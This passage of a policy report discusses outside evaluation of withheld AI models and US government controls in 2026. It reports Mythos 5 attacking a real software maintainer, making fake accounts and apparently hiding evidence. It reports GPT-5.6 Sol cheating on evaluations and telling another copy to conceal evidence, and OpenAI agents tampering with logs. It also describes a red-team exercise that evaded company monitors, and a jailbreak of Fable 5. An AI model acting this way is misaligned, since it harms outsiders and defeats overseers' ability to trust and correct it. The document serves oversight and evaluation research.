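They are still a warning about vetted access, because outside testers rely on the same kind of environment. The developer's interface controls nearly everything a model can do when it only answers questions, but an agent's commands take effect on the tester's machines, so the tester decides what the agent can reach. Keeping the weights on Anthropic's servers did not protect the GitHub maintainer. Each additional tester adds another environment that someone could misconfigure, and tests of dangerous abilities often run without the safeguards that might catch the mistake. Anthropic concedes that its spring security drive overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties.

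The record doesn't show that outsiders are more careless than the developer. AISI detected its incident within about three days of the first action. Anthropic took until late July to find incidents from as early as April, and about seven months to find the one from January.

### What the tests revealed

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It found that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

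AISI's incident was worse in some respects than Anthropic's four cases. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents in its cases, whereas AISI saw an apparent cover-up and agents reusing each other's accounts. According to Constantin, Anthropic called the GitHub episode "a serious failure of alignment". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the fake accounts as "a severe form of dishonesty".

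*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's follow-up. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system inventing the responses to its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

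After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would hurt real people. An evaluator who only questioned these models would have judged them too favourably.

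The researchers could read the models' full reasoning, and in many of the attacks it contained nothing about possible harm to real people. When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was a real person, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

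Ordinary use had not revealed this behaviour, and Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of it. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely unless someone has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents it disclosed. The finding matters most for vetted users, because the cyber defenders in Project Glasswing also use Mythos 5 without those classifiers.

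AISI could have learned much of this without exposing real people. A monitor that stopped the run when the model created its first fake account would have revealed the problem. In September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it entirely in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

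Simulations are harder to interpret, though, when a model recognises them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic has a similar problem with its reconstruction of the software package incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet. The July incident provided evidence that simulations can't, because its targets were real people.

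### Rules for isolating outside tests

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. By 31 August it had allowed them to resume, and had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Anthropic says it follows the same rules itself. They address most of what went wrong over the summer:

| Rule | AISI's test | Anthropic's four incidents |
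|---|---|---|
| No internet by default; the only outside connection goes to the model | Internet left on deliberately | Internet left on by mistake |
| Check the isolation before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape under supervision | Wouldn't have helped, because the access was intended | Would probably have revealed the open connection |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Some prompts ruled out the intended solution | In at least two cases, the model had trouble reaching its intended target |
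| State what is in and out of scope | No instruction to stay off the internet | No limits on where to look for the flag |
| Monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves its scope | Only general security monitoring | Mostly checks on samples of transcripts afterwards |

The rules also call for phrasing boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of factual claims ("You do not have internet access"). If such a claim is false, a model that finds real systems has a reason to treat them as fake.

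AISI made similar changes. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It has reviewed how it designs evaluations, and it now monitors them as they run and requires a justification for internet access. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which seems the right standard because the model's behaviour is what is being tested.

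The new rules have drawbacks for research. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Testers who need a connection must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that leaves its scope, which gives the company some influence over how outsiders examine its models. The live monitor is also supposed to read the model's reasoning, so testers need access to that text. Reading the reasoning doesn't guarantee detection. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed the software package incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated, although the company's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

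Pauses also leave outsiders less time with new models. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). This may be partly because AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold.

Anthropic wrote these rules for evaluators, who make up only a small part of the vetted tier. At the end of August, it was still developing companion rules for the organisations that use Mythos 5 to defend their own systems.

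## METR and other independent evaluators

Independent evaluators use withheld models to check developers' claims about their models. METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it usually publishes the terms of its access. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, specialises in testing whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals.

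Apollo and AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025. A year later, METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. That is still half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their shallowest level of access.

Apollo's work shows that outsiders can find serious problems through prompts alone. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version after further training.

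### What METR received and found

In August 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, with access to the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer read that reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The public version of METR's report left out the details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that these cuts didn't affect the conclusions, but readers of the public version couldn't check this.

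Three assessments from 2026 differ more in their terms:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Claude Mythos 5.1, September | AI research at Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Final version and a "railfree" one, with raw reasoning | Pre-release version, with visible reasoning | Internal models, including an early Mythos 5.2 |
| Other information | Questionnaire answers; reports of internal incidents | 212 benchmark scores; a questionnaire; one interview | Private risk report; internal data; about 15 interviews |
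| Time | Not given in METR's summary | 10 business days | 11 weeks |
| Developer's control over the text | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could review and edit it | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

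| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals mostly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR (2026) had a similar problem in June, when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The later assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on background trends, with METR's own tests as a supplement. As models become too capable for the available tests to measure, an evaluator needs more information from the developer, and its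 verdict becomes less independent.

OpenAI had already found and disclosed several incidents of misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, including one in which it told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR took the disclosure as a good sign, since a company that catches these problems would probably catch worse ones. But METR warned that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection, and that no test before release can rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

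### Assessing models used only inside a company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment didn't depend on a planned release, so the same approach could cover a model that its developer never sells.

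As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort and found several new vulnerabilities. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and a model has to do most of its planning in text that a monitor can read. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* reports new vulnerabilities there too.

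These exercises are the clearest examples of an evaluator finding something the developer had missed. They required time on the company's premises and knowledge of its systems, which prompting a model through an interface could not have provided.

In the largest assessment so far, METR estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

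METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had no information on this that Anthropic lacked, but it told the public that the evidence was less reassuring than the published summary.

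METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

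### How much the evaluators add to exposure

An evaluator that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them and is an attractive target. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR also disclosed two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. If the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model, the result could have resembled the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April. Evaluators who work on a developer's own machines don't need to keep such keys elsewhere, but they may see far more confidential information than testers who only send prompts.

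### Why permission matters

As far as METR has disclosed, developers have rarely used their powers over its text to change its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on the company's internal report, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. OpenAI's approval was required for METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report, but METR had an informal understanding with the company that this was only to protect confidential information.

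METR has also criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research. In May, METR (2026) said that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey the report cited offered little evidence about the overall risk.

But an evaluator may hold back in ways that redaction notices don't show, because a developer it offends can refuse its next request. METR says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the four-company exercise, any participant could have withdrawn without a public note, according to a machine-written summary of the report. If that is right, a company could have withdrawn over a bad result without readers knowing.

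*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and its people are too close to the people they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The point about authority is the strongest, because METR can't give itself a right of access, whereas hiring and conflict-of-interest rules can improve its staffing and independence.

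### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on a hacking benchmark within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

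On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

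Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says he replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also says they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

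Neither account is detailed enough to settle the matter. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and an employee assigned to brief an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't. The dismissals didn't end OpenAI's dealings with METR, since the results of the monitoring exercise came out two weeks later. Even if OpenAI was right, other employees now have reason to say less to evaluators unless the company tells them clearly what they may share. METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour would have been much less informative without the incidents OpenAI reported to it.

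### University researchers

No developer is publicly known to offer university safety researchers a withheld model for general research. These researchers can seek access in three ways, each with its own restrictions.

The first option is to apply to a programme for cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic accepts published work as evidence of expertise for its Red Team Access tier, so a university security group could qualify. The tier covers authorised security work, and its users agree to monitoring. It doesn't suit a researcher who wants to study flattery or hidden goals, but the public Fable 5.2 may be enough for that.

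A researcher can also work with an established evaluator, as Greenblatt did when he joined the Hugging Face investigation as a METR contractor. The evaluator's confidentiality agreement and the developer's review of the text would then normally apply. Academics may find these terms hard to accept, since they need to publish their evidence and let others repeat the work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders keep access to a model after a newer version replaces it, which would make the work easier to repeat.

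The remaining option is to work for a developer, which gives the deepest access but removes the researcher's independence. In October 2026, Anthropic named four organisations as current or possible evaluators, none of which is a university.

### What would give evaluators a firmer claim

As Charnock and colleagues explain, the European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Two of its three standards for what is appropriate, "best practice" and "the state of the art", depend on what the industry already does. If every developer gives evaluators a week to prompt its model, each can argue that it has followed best practice.

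AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, ties access to the purpose of the test. Its "minimum operating conditions" include "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator looking for deliberately hidden abilities could use this wording to argue for permission to fine-tune the model, the most useful method in AISI's sandbagging game. But neither AEF-1 nor AISI's paper lists which kind of access each test requires, so the evaluator still has to negotiate.

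Brundage and colleagues proposed a more definite scale in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If each audit were labeled with its level, a customer or regulator could tell how much to trust a clean result.

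Anthropic has gone further than other developers in placing outside evaluators inside the company. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

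Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a real improvement on the right to redact anything non-public, which still applied to the acceleration assessment METR published in November. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose who examines it.

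Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that no standards for this work exist yet, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired before the standards they should check against are settled. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor that only reviews documents and has no access to withheld models.

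### Developers' objections

Of the objections to outside testing, the burden on developers is the easiest to answer. Testing takes up engineers' and security staff's time, though Charnock and colleagues point out that common standards would shorten the negotiations. METR charges nothing, so developers mostly contribute staff time and computing power. This would still be harder for smaller developers than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

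The objection about secrecy is more serious, because evaluators can carry know-how from one developer to another. METR agrees that developers should be able to check reports for confidential details. Publishing how Anthropic speeds up its research could also help less careful companies do the same, so some of the redactions may have been good for safety. But this is a reason to limit what evaluators publish, and only a weak reason to limit their access. When a finding depends on redacted evidence, a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms could examine that evidence and say whether it agrees with the finding.

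Developers also worry that long evaluations will delay releases, since twenty working days is a long time in a market where companies release new models every few weeks. But they normally have a working model well before they sell it, and evaluators can start then. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. However, METR had tested an early snapshot, and a developer can change a model a lot in seven weeks. Evaluators could do most of the slow work on the early version and spend a few days at the end repeating the most important tests on the final one.

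## The United States government as tester and gatekeeper in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the US government was testing unreleased AI models but, much like METR, needed the developers' permission to do so. By the end of June, the government had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and was giving feedback on OpenAI's list of early customers.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Department of Commerce's AI testing body. On 5 May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the total to five companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024 and continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

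Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI tests the models in classified environments. Testers there can use secret information, such as details about weapons or government networks, that they couldn't type into a commercial interface. But they usually need a security clearance, and the results may stay secret.

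CAISI can also assess models after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. It isn't publicly known whether CAISI uses the models on the companies' servers or runs its own copies.

Around the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them and the government. Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June.

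### Mythos and the classified systems

American intelligence agencies also used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own classified systems. One of the two public accounts of this test is much more dramatic than the other.

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, as his source, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

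On 23 June, an unnamed official told the Associated Press only that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems during a test. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the official didn't say the model had exploited the vulnerabilities, and that nobody claims it compromised a real system.

The official's version is safer to rely on, although it comes from a single anonymous person. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and a briefing about flaws in most systems could easily be misremembered as one about break-ins. Still, he named his source, and the NSA hasn't publicly corrected him.

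Neither account gives the number of flaws, how serious they were, or what human experts would have found in the same time. The agencies were testing systems they knew well, so they may also have given the model a head start. The test probably helped the agencies repair their networks, but outside researchers learned less from it than from AISI's published results on simulated networks.

Public accounts also don't establish where the model was running or how the agencies used it. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so Mythos could have acted on one directly only if somebody had installed a copy inside it. The agencies could also have given the model code and network descriptions on a separate machine, or had staff carry out its suggestions by hand.

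### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directed agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

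The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government would therefore get the model before even a small vetted tier, and this could also apply to a model that the developer never intends to sell.

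An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators.

The order rests on the president's authority over federal agencies and places no duty on companies. One clause rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. The order refers to "access" throughout and never mentions model weights, so a developer could meet its terms by giving officials an account to use the model.

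It offers little to people who study AI. The trusted partnerships are meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which suits a power company or a security firm better than a university laboratory. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. RUSI quotes the letter's justification, a concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The quoted phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export rules can treat giving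 controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive could cover foreign staff in California.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to do so to ensure compliance. It presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

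The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, the public model. The company says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

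The US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and no tester found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the government acted on a narrower jailbreak. Either the tests had missed something that officials considered serious, or the officials who wrote the directive applied a stricter standard than the testers did. The public can't tell which, because the government hasn't published its evidence.

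The directive gave the government no additional access to the models. It reduced the number of people who could misuse them, but did nothing to stop a thief who already had the weights. It also took Mythos 5 away from the cyber defenders in Project Glasswing, although the reported jailbreak involved Fable 5.

### Two restricted releases on 26 June

After two weeks, the government partly lifted the directive. Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned later. Officials may have let Mythos 5, the less restricted model, return first because they trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

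On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration approved the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company told the government about the partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed clearance, but that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. It isn't clear what would have happened if officials had objected to a customer and OpenAI had disagreed.

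No known legal order backed the request. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the directive was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch of OpenAI's model on 8 July. OpenAI launched it the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

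Customers used GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's interface and coding tool, so they didn't get the weights. OpenAI says it previewed the models' capabilities for the government, which could mean anything from a presentation to weeks of testing. The results OpenAI published with the preview came from its own tests, in which the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack.

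Other developers also gave the government early access. Google said on 21 July that it had done so for its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects vulnerability reports from companies and agencies, coordinates how they are checked, and decides which flaws to repair first. This could help with the backlog of repairs from Project Glasswing, though a central list of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves.

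The official announcement contains nothing about who may use AI models. But according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two people told CNBC that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. One source said that under Gold Eagle, the White House would decide which companies could use new models.

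A White House official replied that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The sources could still be right, since approving a list of partners is different from approving a release. The June order provides for joint selection of trusted partners, but in a different section from the clearinghouse, so CNBC's source may have attributed that power to the wrong programme.

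Government review appears in Anthropic's October rules only for the highest cyber tier, which is consistent with a narrower version of the report. The government seems to help decide who gets the fewest restrictions, while Anthropic still decides on most other users.

### A framework that only participants can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but didn't disclose its contents, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether any allied government could become a trusted partner.

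Citing leaked terms, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees" would have limited access.

The rule's effect depends on whose environments and employees it refers to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would temporarily limit the developer's internal use of unreleased models, which is one of the main risks of a withheld model. If the environments belong to the government, the developer would be handing over a copy of the weights.

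| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | What the government got | Where the weights were |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Voluntary agreements | Tests before and after release, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Not public |
| Test on classified systems, reported in June | No special power known | Use of Mythos on its own systems | Not public; possibly a copy inside a classified network |
| Executive order, 2 June | President's authority over agencies | The option of up to 30 days' access, if developers agree | Not specified |
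| Directive, 12 June | Export controls | A ban on foreign users; no new access | No transfer reported |
| Return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Partial lifting of the directive | Control over the model's return | No transfer reported |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | A request | A preview of its capabilities; customers' names | No transfer reported |
| Gold Eagle, July | Executive order | Reports of software flaws; reportedly a say over partners | No transfer reported |
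| Framework, August | Executive order; voluntary | Up to 30 days' review before release | "High-security environments" with no named owner |

A government copy, like a copy at a cloud company, would give thieves another target, although a classified network might be harder to break into than a company's servers. The developer also couldn't watch how officials used the model or be sure that they had deleted it after 30 days.

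Since the summer, the government's new steps have mostly concerned how companies control themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. In December, the White House set a year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors.

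The government has also become a customer, since American public bodies have been able to use Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence from 30 November.

### Whether the security case justifies the restrictions

Officials argue that models this good at hacking could help criminals and hostile states. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in that claim. Even the official's cautious account of the test on classified systems supports the concern about hostile states, since a foreign intelligence service with the same model might find similar flaws.

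The case for limiting Mythos is stronger than the case for switching off Fable. Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would give Fable's users the hacking capabilities of Mythos. But the jailbreak Anthropic describes was far from universal. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing it down, though some outsiders agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

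More than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason. These two points are in tension, because if other models are nearly as good, attackers gain little from Mythos but defenders also lose little without it. The letter is most convincing about the suddenness of the ban, because a security team loses time if it has to switch tools overnight in the middle of a project.

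OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It said government control of access shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI also loses sales when it delays a model, but its concern about delay is reasonable. A full 30-day review followed by a 13-day partner preview, like the one for GPT-5.6, would make the public wait 43 days, including independent researchers without a partnership.

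Testing an early version, as METR did with Mythos 5.2, would avoid some of this delay. But at the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

The restrictions also do nothing about foreign models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called this concerning and warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that others ignored. One benchmark doesn't show that K3 was equally good at hacking, but restricting American models becomes less useful as unrestricted rivals get closer to them in ability.

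### Whether the rules should be secret

Critics with very different politics object that nobody outside the process can read the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected the policy to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's. Discussing GPT-5.6, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." She has co-sponsored a bill to move oversight of these models to a civilian body, but it hadn't become law by December.

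The secrecy also has commercial effects. Trusted-partner status may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, but companies can't find out how to qualify. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller companies told Nolan they feared customers would prefer models the government had reviewed.

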